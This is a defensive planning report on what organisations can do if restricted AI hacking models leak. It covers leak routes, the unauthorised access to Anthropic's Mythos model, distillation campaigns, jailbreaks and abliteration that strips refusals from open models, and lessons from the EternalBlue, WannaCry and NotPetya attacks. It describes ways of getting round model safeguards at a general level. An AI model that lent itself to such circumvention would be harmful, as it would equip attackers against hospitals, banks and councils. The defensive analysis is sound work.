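# Defensive planning when dangerous AI hacking capabilities may leak, be stolen or be extracted

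## The planning assumption and the terms it needs

Some AI models can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. A company can use such a model to repair its own systems, but a criminal can use it to break into them, so developers restrict the strongest versions by approving users individually, blocking certain requests, or both. Defensive planning for a capability leak starts from the possibility that these restrictions fail. A capability leak is any event that lets people the developer did not approve use a model's hacking ability. The security manager of a hospital, a bank or a town council cannot prevent a leak and may not hear of it when it happens. The manager therefore has to decide what to do now, on the assumption that the ability will reach criminals at an unknown date.

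The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the ability in question fairly exactly. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared the danger thresholds in their safety policies. Two thresholds recur, one for a model that lets people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks and one for a system that runs a whole attack with no human involved. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days (flaws for which no patch exists when attackers begin to use them) as a major marker. Meta's threshold is the automated takeover of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, for example one with every patch installed and a second proof of identity required at login. A planner who takes this threshold seriously has to plan for an attacker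 who can break into a well-maintained network.

### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into an organisation takes a series of steps, which security specialists call the kill chain. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, divides it into seven steps, from the first scan of the target to control of its whole network. Four are enough for planning: finding a way in, gaining privileges, moving to other machines, and theft or damage.

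Attackers get in by finding an exploitable flaw in what the organisation exposes to the internet, or by stealing an employee's login. A capable model speeds this up. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), the newest models can reportedly cut the work of finding a flaw and building an exploit from months to hours. Witts (2026) reported a similar gain for defenders in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*, where the UK government was using such models to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to uncover.

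Writing exploits faster can lengthen the exposure window, the time during which a working exploit exists and an organisation's system is still unpatched. Suppose the organisation installs patches twenty days after a flaw becomes public. If criminals need thirty days to write an exploit, the system is patched before they finish. If they need one day, the system is exposed for nineteen days under the same patching schedule.

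The first machine or account usually gives an intruder little, perhaps one employee's mail and a few shared folders. The next step is to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator. That takes expertise, because the intruder has to recognise which of an unfamiliar system's many small misconfigurations matters. People with this expertise have been scarce, and most of them do legitimate work. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that the long training behind a dangerous skill usually instils a moral code as well, and that an AI adviser gives people the ability without the training.

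Lateral movement is the intruder's spread from the first compromised machine to others. An AI agent, a model that works through many steps by itself using tools such as a command line, can do this without a human intruder's limits on time and attention. Anthropic expects that attackers will come to differ mainly in their scaffolding, the code and tools they build around a model to let it chain the stages of an attack together. The Singaporean agency concludes that defenders should be able to detect a stolen login and respond within minutes, rather than the hours that used to be acceptable.

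At the last stage the intruder copies data, encrypts it for ransom or stops machines from working. Someone who already controls the network needs little further skill for this, so a model helps mostly with scale, by letting one crew handle many victims at once. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, partly attributes the modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that a sophisticated operation needed. CNAS wrote in September 2025 that AI systems were only beginning to be able to remove that bottleneck. Within a year Booz Allen reported that a leading model could carry out the full attack chain against a real network on its own.

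How much of this is new to defenders is disputed. *Securing the age of AI*, a BCS interview with Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, reports that attackers use AI mainly to work faster, and less to do anything more sophisticated. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, agreed in November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". But these judgements concern attacks with the models and tools that criminals already have. A leaked restricted model could also give attackers a supply of flaws that no defender has seen. A sensible plan therefore covers both familiar attacks in greater number and at greater speed, and the occasional attack through a flaw for which no patch existed.

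### Routes of a capability leak

There are six main ways in which a restricted ability can reach outsiders.

- Stolen weights: a model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and they fit in files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough computing power can run the model out of the developer's sight and strip out its safeguards.
- An insider: an employee, contractor or business partner with legitimate access passes on the weights or the access, or uses the model for a private purpose.
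- A compromised account: an outsider uses the login or access key of an approved customer, by theft or by purchase from an illegal reseller. The model stays on the developer's machines.
- A jailbreak: an ordinary user finds an input that makes the model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Underground marketplaces sell models in this condition, as Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July.
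- Distillation: someone collects a model's outputs in bulk and trains another model on them, which then acquires some of the original's abilities. In September 2026 the NSA, the US National Security Agency, joined the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA in warning that Chinese AI companies were doing this to American models on an industrial scale.
- An equivalent open-weight release: another developer publishes a model of similar ability that anyone can download, run and modify, including by removing its safeguards.

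An open-weight release breaks no rules, and the restricted model is neither stolen nor leaked. For a hospital or a bank, though, the result is the same as if it had been stolen, so this kind of release belongs in the plan. It also gives the clearest view of the adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi performed competitively with both on structured security tasks but was weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. On that evidence, the buffer lasted weeks for routine hacking work and longer for the most dangerous work.

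The organisation's defences face the same attack however the attacker got access to the model, so the manager does not need to know the route. The route matters a good deal to the developer, who can close an account but cannot recall a file once it has been copied.

### Compensating controls

An organisation that cannot stop a leak, and often cannot patch in time, needs substitutes for the security measures it lacks. US government security standards call these *compensating controls*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes baselines, which are sets of security measures for systems of low, moderate or high impact. Its glossary defines compensating controls as those "employed in lieu of the controls in the baselines" that provide "equivalent or comparable protection for a system or organization". An older NIST entry, *compensating security control*, takes much the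 same wording from a glossary for US national security systems, but omits the privacy controls included in the current definition.

The payment card industry's Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to organisations that handle card data, is stricter. WithPCI's *Appendix B Compensating Controls* reproduces the relevant text. An organisation may consider a compensating control only when a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting a requirement as stated. The substitute must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, has a separate procedure for organisations that could comply but choose a different design, and it bars assessors from assessing controls they helped to design.

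For example, a hospital may have a scanner that runs on an operating system for which the manufacturer no longer issues patches, and which the hospital cannot afford to replace. Patching would be the proper control, but no patches are available, so the exposure window for any known flaw never closes. The hospital instead puts the scanner on an isolated part of its network, where it can exchange data only with the image archive and one maintenance workstation. This is segmentation, which prevents machines in one part of a network from reaching those in another without permission.

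The flaw remains, and anyone who reaches the scanner can still exploit it, but an intruder on a receptionist's computer has no direct path to the scanner. Whether this protection is comparable to a patch depends on how well it is maintained. The archive and the workstation are now part of the scanner's defences, and one forgotten remote-support connection would expose the scanner again.

Government advice on AI already relies on such substitutes. For systems that cannot support multi-factor authentication, the Singaporean agency recommends accepting connections only from approved addresses. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) tells defenders to find every system they expose to the internet, check whether each needs to be exposed, and choose compensating controls for those that do.

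Defenders also use the term more broadly, for a measure that takes over when another has failed. In that sense, when a capability leaks, the developer's restriction on access has failed and the organisation compensates on its own network. Some of these measures are hard barriers, which remove a route of attack altogether. Others are friction controls, which only make an attack slower, more tedious or more expensive.

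### Planning assumptions and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong. For example, the NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2027 judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more states and other groups the means to break into systems. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

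A planning assumption is a condition that a designer adopts to see whether the design would still work under it. Singapore's April 2026 advisory relies on one. The agency had no indication at the time that anyone was misusing the new models' abilities, but still told organisations to prepare.

The best-known assumption of this kind in computer security is "assume breach", a principle of zero trust. Zero trust is an approach to network design in which no user or device gets access merely for being inside the network. The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) tells defenders to work on "the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment", and the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) repeats the rule almost word for word. An organisation that follows it denies access by default, gives each account only the rights its work requires,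 and records and inspects activity inside the network.

The NSA gives an example of an attacker who takes over an employee's device through the internet. On a traditional network, the attacker uses the employee's login to map the network, gains privileges, moves laterally and reaches vast stores of data. On a zero-trust network, the attacker still takes over the device, but segmentation limits what the device can reach and the employee's role limits what data it can read. The example is an illustration, and the NSA provides no measurements with it.

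Such a rule can be sound even if the event is unlikely. Let *c* be the yearly cost of a control, *d* the loss it would prevent if a strong attacker came, and *p* the chance of that in a given year. The control pays for itself when *p* × *d* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*d*. Suppose a control costs £50,000 a year and would prevent a loss of £2 million. It is worth having if the yearly chance is above 2.5 per cent. If it also prevents £30,000 a year in expected losses from ordinary criminals, the remaining cost is £20,000 and the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The manager only has to judge roughly whether the risk is above or below that threshold, and can do so without predicting the date of the leak.

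Another reason to begin early is that defences take time to put in place. The NSA says zero trust "cannot be implemented overnight", and the same is true of dividing up an old network or replacing unsupported machines. An organisation that waits for news of a leak before starting will need these defences before they are ready.

The main worry about planning this way is that it may waste money, or give AI developers an excuse to protect their models badly. The complaint about money has some substance, since the NSA itself warns that zero trust takes significant resources and that administrators may tire of constantly denying access and assuming an intrusion. But most of the recommended work is worth doing even without a leak. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), calls for less exposure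 to the internet, faster patching, the replacement of unsupported systems, stronger logins and rehearsed plans for incidents, and adds that "these actions are not new". The worry about waste is stronger for expensive measures that only an exceptional attacker would justify. For those, the manager has to estimate *p* honestly, and "assume breach" does not justify setting it at 100 per cent.

Protecting models and protecting networks reduce different parts of the same risk. The expected loss from a leak is roughly the chance that attackers obtain the ability, times the chance that they then succeed against the organisation, times the damage. Halving either chance halves the expected loss, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. Schneier expects developers' guardrails to fail in the long run because small open models will be able to do the same work. Even if that is right, a developer who keeps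 a model secure for another year gives a hospital another year to isolate a scanner from its network. The delay also gives some protection to organisations that will never make such changes. CNAS recommends both stronger cyber defence and better information security at AI developers.

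## How restricted AI hacking capability has reached outsiders

In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people the company had not approved began using the model, which it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. Capability leaks are therefore not just theoretical, but this is one case by one route, and the evidence for other routes is uneven. US agencies have described distillation in detail, and anyone can browse open-weight models whose safeguards have been removed, but there is much less public evidence of weight theft.

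### The Mythos incident

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and web browser in tests, and had written working exploits for some of them. Anthropic engineers with no security training set it to work overnight and had complete exploits by morning. The company gave the model only to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. These were eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations.

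Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group's members used a Discord channel to collect information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's source, an anonymous person familiar with the matter, supplied documentation. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

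The group needed both access to a system that could reach Mythos and the model's address on that system. The access seems to have come from a member who, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, worked for Anthropic as a third-party contractor. The members then guessed the address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, which they knew from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI developers with training data.

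Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the hackers had entered Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another criminal group had already compromised. They had allegedly taken about four terabytes of data. A weakness in a supplier's software helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos, even though the model's developer had no part in the LiteLLM or Mercor breaches.

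Accounts of the contractor's role differ a little, though all rely on Bloomberg's reporting. Tom's Hardware describes a worker who got into the protected environment and then let colleagues in, while The Next Web says only that someone employed at a contractor appears to have helped. The difference matters because a developer would treat a deliberate insider differently from a careless one. In either case, the developer was relying on a guessable address to protect the model and on a supplier to check who was using it.

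Nobody has published the number of people with legitimate access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was probably in the thousands across the approved companies, and that a leak was nearly inevitable. A simple calculation supports him and shows how much the number of users matters. If *n* people have access and each has a chance *q* of passing it on, carelessly or deliberately, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If each person's chance is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about 86 per cent with 2,000 people and about 4 per cent with 40. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that people behave independently, which people in the same company do not.

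Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reported in June that Anthropic would give roughly 150 more organisations access to the model, bringing the total to about 200. The expansion lets the new organisations start repairing their software earlier, but it also increases the number of people who could leak the model.

As far as anyone has reported, the group did no harm with Mythos. It used the model regularly but ran no cyberattacks, and said its motive was curiosity. According to Tom's Hardware, the members kept to simple jobs such as making websites to avoid being noticed by Anthropic. They still had access when Fortune published Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on 23 April, sixteen days after they started. A criminal group with the same access could have spent those days collecting exploits, and would have kept them after losing access to the model.

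Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. It did not confirm when the access began, how large the group was or how it got in. Lindner argued that if a random Discord forum could get the model, then China already had it, but this is a guess that no evidence in the case supports. The incident does show that outsiders can get a restricted model before the defenders the restriction is meant to favour. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) reports that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency.

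### Copying by distillation

The Mythos group had access to a model that stayed on someone else's machines. In distillation, an outsider instead trains a separate model on the original's answers and can keep it.

In *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory dated September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the advisory's release to 8 September and calls it the US government's most detailed public account of the practice. The table lists the main allegations.

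| Company | Period | Models it queried, among others | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3 in reasoning, agent work, writing and legal tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Training Kimi K2 and K3; software engineering and mathematics |
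| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Improving its models' software engineering and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro | Training M2 in reasoning and software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Improving Step 4 at coding and agent work |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Building its own models |

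The agencies' dates may be unreliable. They say DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used.

The developers had made similar charges themselves. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) recounts disclosures from February 2026, when Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily generate in a few weeks, so a developer that checks accounts one at a time may see nothing odd. The three agencies also describe companies spreading their requests over several providers and switching automatically when one blocks them.

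China's reply on record is to an earlier version of the accusation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, circulated a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. China's foreign ministry called the description slander, according to 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*, which relays an Ars Technica report. The accusers also have their own interests, since American developers compete with these companies and the US government treats AI as a contest with China.

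Defenders mainly need to know whether a copied model inherits the original's hacking ability, and the evidence on this is only indirect. The skills that the agencies list for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun include coding, reasoning and agent work, which all help an attacker, but not finding and exploiting flaws. A developer that blocks hacking requests also prevents copiers from collecting the answers.

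Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's view that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he also thinks the copiers can strip out security protections but cannot reproduce the originals' full capabilities. The independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 is consistent with this, since that model fell behind its American rivals on the most dangerous work.

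The allegation about Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, should concern defenders most. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking, to the public in June 2026, according to a page from Rep. Liccardo's office. The agencies say that by early September, Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of Fable data to train K3. If so, a company outside Anthropic's control had obtained training data from a version of the restricted model within about three months of Fable's release. The advisory contains no test of whether K3 acquired anything like Mythos's skill at exploiting flaws.

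More copying is likely because the incentive is strong. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese developers are short of capital, talent and chips, and so increasingly compete by illegitimate means. Copying may also get cheaper. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw at OpenAI through which researchers could move reasoning, which is valuable training material, from one model to another.

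### Resold access and jailbreaks

A company that distils on this scale needs thousands of accounts, some of them in countries where the developer does not sell. A grey market supplies them. The three agencies describe intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which pass a customer's requests on to an American model so that the developer sees only the intermediary. Buyers also purchase premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. Some legitimate services that offer many models through one connection also automatically obscure details about the user.

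The advisory concerns AI companies, but others could use the same method. A criminal who buys resold access avoids the developer's identity and location checks, but gets the same model as any other customer, with the usual safeguards. If the developer closes the reseller's account, everyone using it loses access until the reseller opens another. The buyer cannot easily get a model reserved for named organisations this way, unless someone in one of those organisations sells or loses access to it.

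AI models' safeguards have held up poorly against jailbreaks in tests. The law firm Akerman cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models jailbroke other models through conversation, with an overall success rate of 97 per cent.

A provider can at least withdraw hosted access quickly. In June 2026 Amazon told the US government that its researchers might have found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. Anthropic disputed how serious Amazon's finding was, and CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that older Claude models and Chinese open-weight models could already do what Amazon had described. If that is correct, the order inconvenienced many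 defenders, while an attacker could have switched to an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

### Open-weight models with their safeguards removed

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers. The only safeguard in the download is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which the user can undo by altering the weights.

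Removing a model's safeguards used to take expertise. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes abliteration, a recent technique that suppresses a model's ability to refuse. At the end of May 2026, Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable AI models, listed over 6,000 models altered in this way, up from about 600 in 2024. Akerman reports that a free tool now automates the process in minutes on consumer hardware and needs no specialist knowledge. In 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had already found a growing number of models modified to get round their safeguards, after examining 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face.

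These figures count published files, which is a poor guide to the danger because several may be versions of the same original and some are too small to be much use to an attacker. More importantly, removing a model's refusals adds no skill, so a model that could not find a zero-day before the change still cannot find one. Defenders need to know how capable the best altered model is, because an attacker needs only one.

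Running a large model takes expensive hardware, which used to keep some people out. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a start-up now removes that obstacle by renting out open-weight models without their safeguards, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser. It advertises them for offensive cyber operations and for testing defences. Its co-founder argues that defenders must be able to imitate bad actors to move quickly, while critics warn of misuse. Both are plausible, because security teams and criminals can each use such a service to learn a lot about what a criminal's model would do to a network.

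The wider case for open weights rests on the same argument. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay in defence of open models, argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer", and accuses companies with closed models of lobbying to hold back their competitors. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending details of its security weaknesses to an outside company. But this helps only if the hospital has someone to run the model and fix the weaknesses it finds, and many organisations have no one to do this.

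### How far open models are behind

The adaptation buffer for a restricted model depends largely on how long open-weight models take to match it. CyberScoop estimates that open-weight models usually trail the largest AI companies by six to eight months. This is a journalist's estimate of general progress over several years and isn't based on measurements of hacking ability. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, an open-weight model would match it between early October and early December 2026.

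Other estimates are similar. According to Leodex, Anthropic warned in June that competitors might release similar models within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027. The warning covered all competitors, and a closed model would not have the same effect as an open one. The Five Eyes agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year. Andrew Garbarino, the chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that China was months, "if not now weeks", from matching American models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* argues that open models have almost caught up already, citing GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

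The disagreement comes partly from measuring different things. An open model can match a closed one at writing software and still be well behind it at exploiting flaws, as Kimi 2.5 was. The gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Developers often have stronger models in private use than those they sell, so an open model two months behind the best public model may be much further behind the best restricted one. Several of these speakers also stand to gain a customer, a budget or lighter rules.

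It is safer to plan around the lower end of the range. A town council that needs nine months to segment its network will not finish within a buffer of six to eight months if it starts on the day of the announcement. Preparing for the longest estimate would leave the council exposed if the shortest is right, whereas finishing a few months early would do it little harm.

### Theft of the weights

No theft of a frontier model's weights from its developer appears to be publicly documented. The Mythos group used the model where it was running, and the September advisory accuses the six Chinese companies of collecting outputs. They would have little need to collect outputs on such a scale if they had the weights.

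The closest public precedent is a leak by approved users. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its new language model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy on a public forum. Meta had no way to get the weights back. LLaMA had no hacking ability worth restricting, but the case shows how quickly a file can spread once many people have it.

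RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues, is the best-known study of the problem. It identifies 38 distinct ways attackers might get at a model's weights, from bribing staff to compromising suppliers, and defines five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, though the researchers thought no developer could reach it soon. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. The study is now more than two years old, and it describes possible routes of attack but doesn't show how well any company protects its weights today.

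A planner should therefore treat weight theft as possible, but has no record from which to estimate how often it happens. This uncertainty matters less because developers regularly release open-weight models, which can do a hospital the same harm.

### Leaks that nobody has reported

The public record contains only leaks that someone noticed and disclosed. The Mythos incident became public because a person talked to Bloomberg and the group was willing to demonstrate its access. A criminal gang or an intelligence service would have had strong reasons to keep its access secret. The known cases therefore over-represent intruders who show off their access, and their harmless behaviour is a poor guide to what others would do.

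The number of leaks that never become public is unknown but could be large. If developers detected half of all leaks and disclosed one in five of those, only a tenth of leaks would become public. If they detected and disclosed nearly all leaks, the public record would be almost complete. Planners cannot tell from anything published so far which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

Detection also depends on how outsiders got access. A developer can search its logs for suspicious accounts, but it has no logs when someone runs a model on their own computer. For open-weight models, evidence of misuse has to come from victims, who can rarely tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. A year with few reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that restrictions were working.

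### The routes compared

The table shows what each route gives an outsider and what the developer can still do about it. An insider who takes the weights belongs in the first row.

| Route | What the outsider gets | Do the developer's safeguards still apply? | Can the developer revoke access? | What trace is left? | How many people can benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The complete model, to run and alter | No, the thief can remove them | No | Possibly signs of the copying, but none of later use | One group at first; anyone with the hardware if the thief publishes the file |
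| Insider who shares access | Use of the hosted model, including a restricted one | Yes, at the level set for approved users | Yes, once the developer finds out | Usage logs under an approved name | Usually a small group |
| Stolen or resold account | Use of the hosted model | Yes, at the level set for that account | Yes, though a reseller can open another account | Usage logs, with the real user hidden behind the account | Many, if a reseller serves them |
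| Jailbreak | Answers that the hosted model should refuse | Only those that the jailbreak does not defeat | Yes, by closing accounts and blocking the method | The requests themselves, in the developer's logs | Anyone who learns the method, until the developer blocks it |
| Distillation | A separate model with some of the original's abilities | No, the copier decides on new ones | The developer can stop further queries but cannot recall the copy | Many queries, often spread over thousands of accounts | The copier's customers; anyone with the hardware if the copier publishes the weights |
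| Equivalent open-weight release | A complete model of similar ability | No, the user can remove them | No | Download counts, but no record of use | Anyone with the hardware or the money to rent it |

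## What happened after earlier leaks of hacking tools

The group that got into Mythos did no reported harm, so that case shows little about what a leak could do to a hospital or a bank. Older hacking tools are a better guide because intelligence agencies and security companies restricted them too, several got out anyway, and auditors, courts and victims have since recorded much of what happened.

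### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was the NSA's exploit for a flaw in Server Message Block version 1 (SMBv1), an old protocol that Windows computers use to share files. It let an attacker run programs on a vulnerable machine over the network without a password. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), reports that the agency kept the exploit to itself for five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained it and published it for anyone to use.

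Microsoft had reportedly received a warning, and it patched the flaw about a month before the release. The dates in the table come from Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the record of the patch, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), MS-ISAC's *Cyber Alert* (2017) and the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the public spending watchdog's inquiry into the attack on the National Health Service (NHS).

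| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft issues the patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 16 March | CISA urges administrators to install it | 2 |
| 17 March | NHS Digital, which ran national IT systems for the NHS, tells hospitals to install it | 3 |
| April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | About 30 |
| 28 April | NHS Digital repeats its alert | 45 |
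| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread between computers without human help. It infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Steinberg and colleagues estimate that it spread to as many as 10,000 computers an hour and caused about $4 billion in losses.

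WannaCry was not aimed specifically at the NHS, but it affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England. The National Audit Office found that 34 of these were locked out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption without being counted as infected, for example because they had shut down their own email as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 GP practices. Five hospitals had to send ambulances elsewhere, and at least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for possible cancer. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at about 19,500. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient. The NHS had not calculated the total cost when the National Audit Office published its report.

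Every infected NHS organisation had Windows machines without the patch. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, a supported version, so their owners could have installed the patch during the previous two months. NHS Digital could not check whether trusts had followed its alerts or force them to do so. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

Trusts also had ways to protect themselves without the patch. About 5 per cent of NHS equipment, including some MRI scanners, still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer issued patches. Trusts could have isolated these machines from the rest of the network, though this would have required some manual work. Properly managed firewalls facing the internet would also have protected an organisation from infection, whether or not it had patched.

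That last finding is a judgement about what would have happened. Comparing infected and uninfected trusts cannot easily confirm it, because luck played a large part and some of the trusts that escaped may have been no better defended than those infected. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher triggered a kill switch in WannaCry, after which it stopped locking machines. NHS England believes this is partly why 29 of the 34 infected trusts were in two regions that the attack reached early in the day.

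The response was slower than it needed to be. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, so trusts reported the attack to various bodies, including the police. Many trusts could not use email, and staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones.

### NotPetya and the limits of patching

Millions of computers still lacked the patch six weeks later, when NotPetya used EternalBlue again. The US government attributed the attack to the Russian military. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) found no connection between the encryption key and each victim's ID number, so the attackers probably could not have restored the files even for victims who paid.

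The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program that about 80 per cent of the country's businesses used. They had broken into its maker's systems by 14 April and later hid malicious code in the program's updates. A firewall that blocked file-sharing traffic from the internet would have stopped WannaCry, but it was little help against an update from a trusted supplier.

Once inside a network, NotPetya spread in two ways. It used EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, both of which the March patch blocked. It also collected the logins stored on an infected machine and used them, through Windows' own administration tools, to enter other machines. CISA judged the stolen logins to be the more effective method in most cases. ISACA's *Petya/NotPetya* therefore warned that even patched systems could be infected. A computer accepts a valid administrator's login no matter who uses it,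 so if a company has patched 999 of its 1,000 machines and the last one holds a login that works on all the others, NotPetya can still reach every machine.

NotPetya stole the logins with a modified version of Mimikatz. Unlike EternalBlue, which was a stolen secret, Mimikatz was a program that anyone could download. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, wrote it to prove that Windows stored passwords unsafely. After Russian agents coerced him into handing over the code, he published it so that defenders could study it too. They did, but it also became a standard tool for criminals.

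Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reported more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and infections in 64 other countries. Few victims outside Ukraine can have expected a Russian attack on that country to affect them. A White House assessment put the total damage at $10 billion. Steinberg and colleagues list losses of $870 million at the drug company Merck, about $400 million at FedEx and nearly $190 million at the food company Mondelēz.

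After NotPetya, CISA recommended more than installing the patch. It told organisations to limit administrator rights to people who needed them, stop workstations from connecting directly to one another, separate their networks and test their backups. CISA did not measure how much each step would have helped, but the first three would have restricted the route that NotPetya used most effectively.

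### How Maersk recovered

The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc installed on a computer in Odessa to file Ukrainian tax returns, and NotPetya spread from there through the company's global network. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*, Maersk's security chief, Andy Powell, says that NotPetya did most of its damage within seven minutes. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the network. The attack destroyed 49,000 laptops and paralysed 17 of the company's 76 ports.

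Maersk's IT managers had already warned about poor patching, outdated operating systems and poor network segmentation, and had planned and budgeted for a network redesign. Steinberg and colleagues report that the redesign never went ahead because such improvements did not count towards IT executives' pay. They conclude that separate networks would have contained much of the damage.

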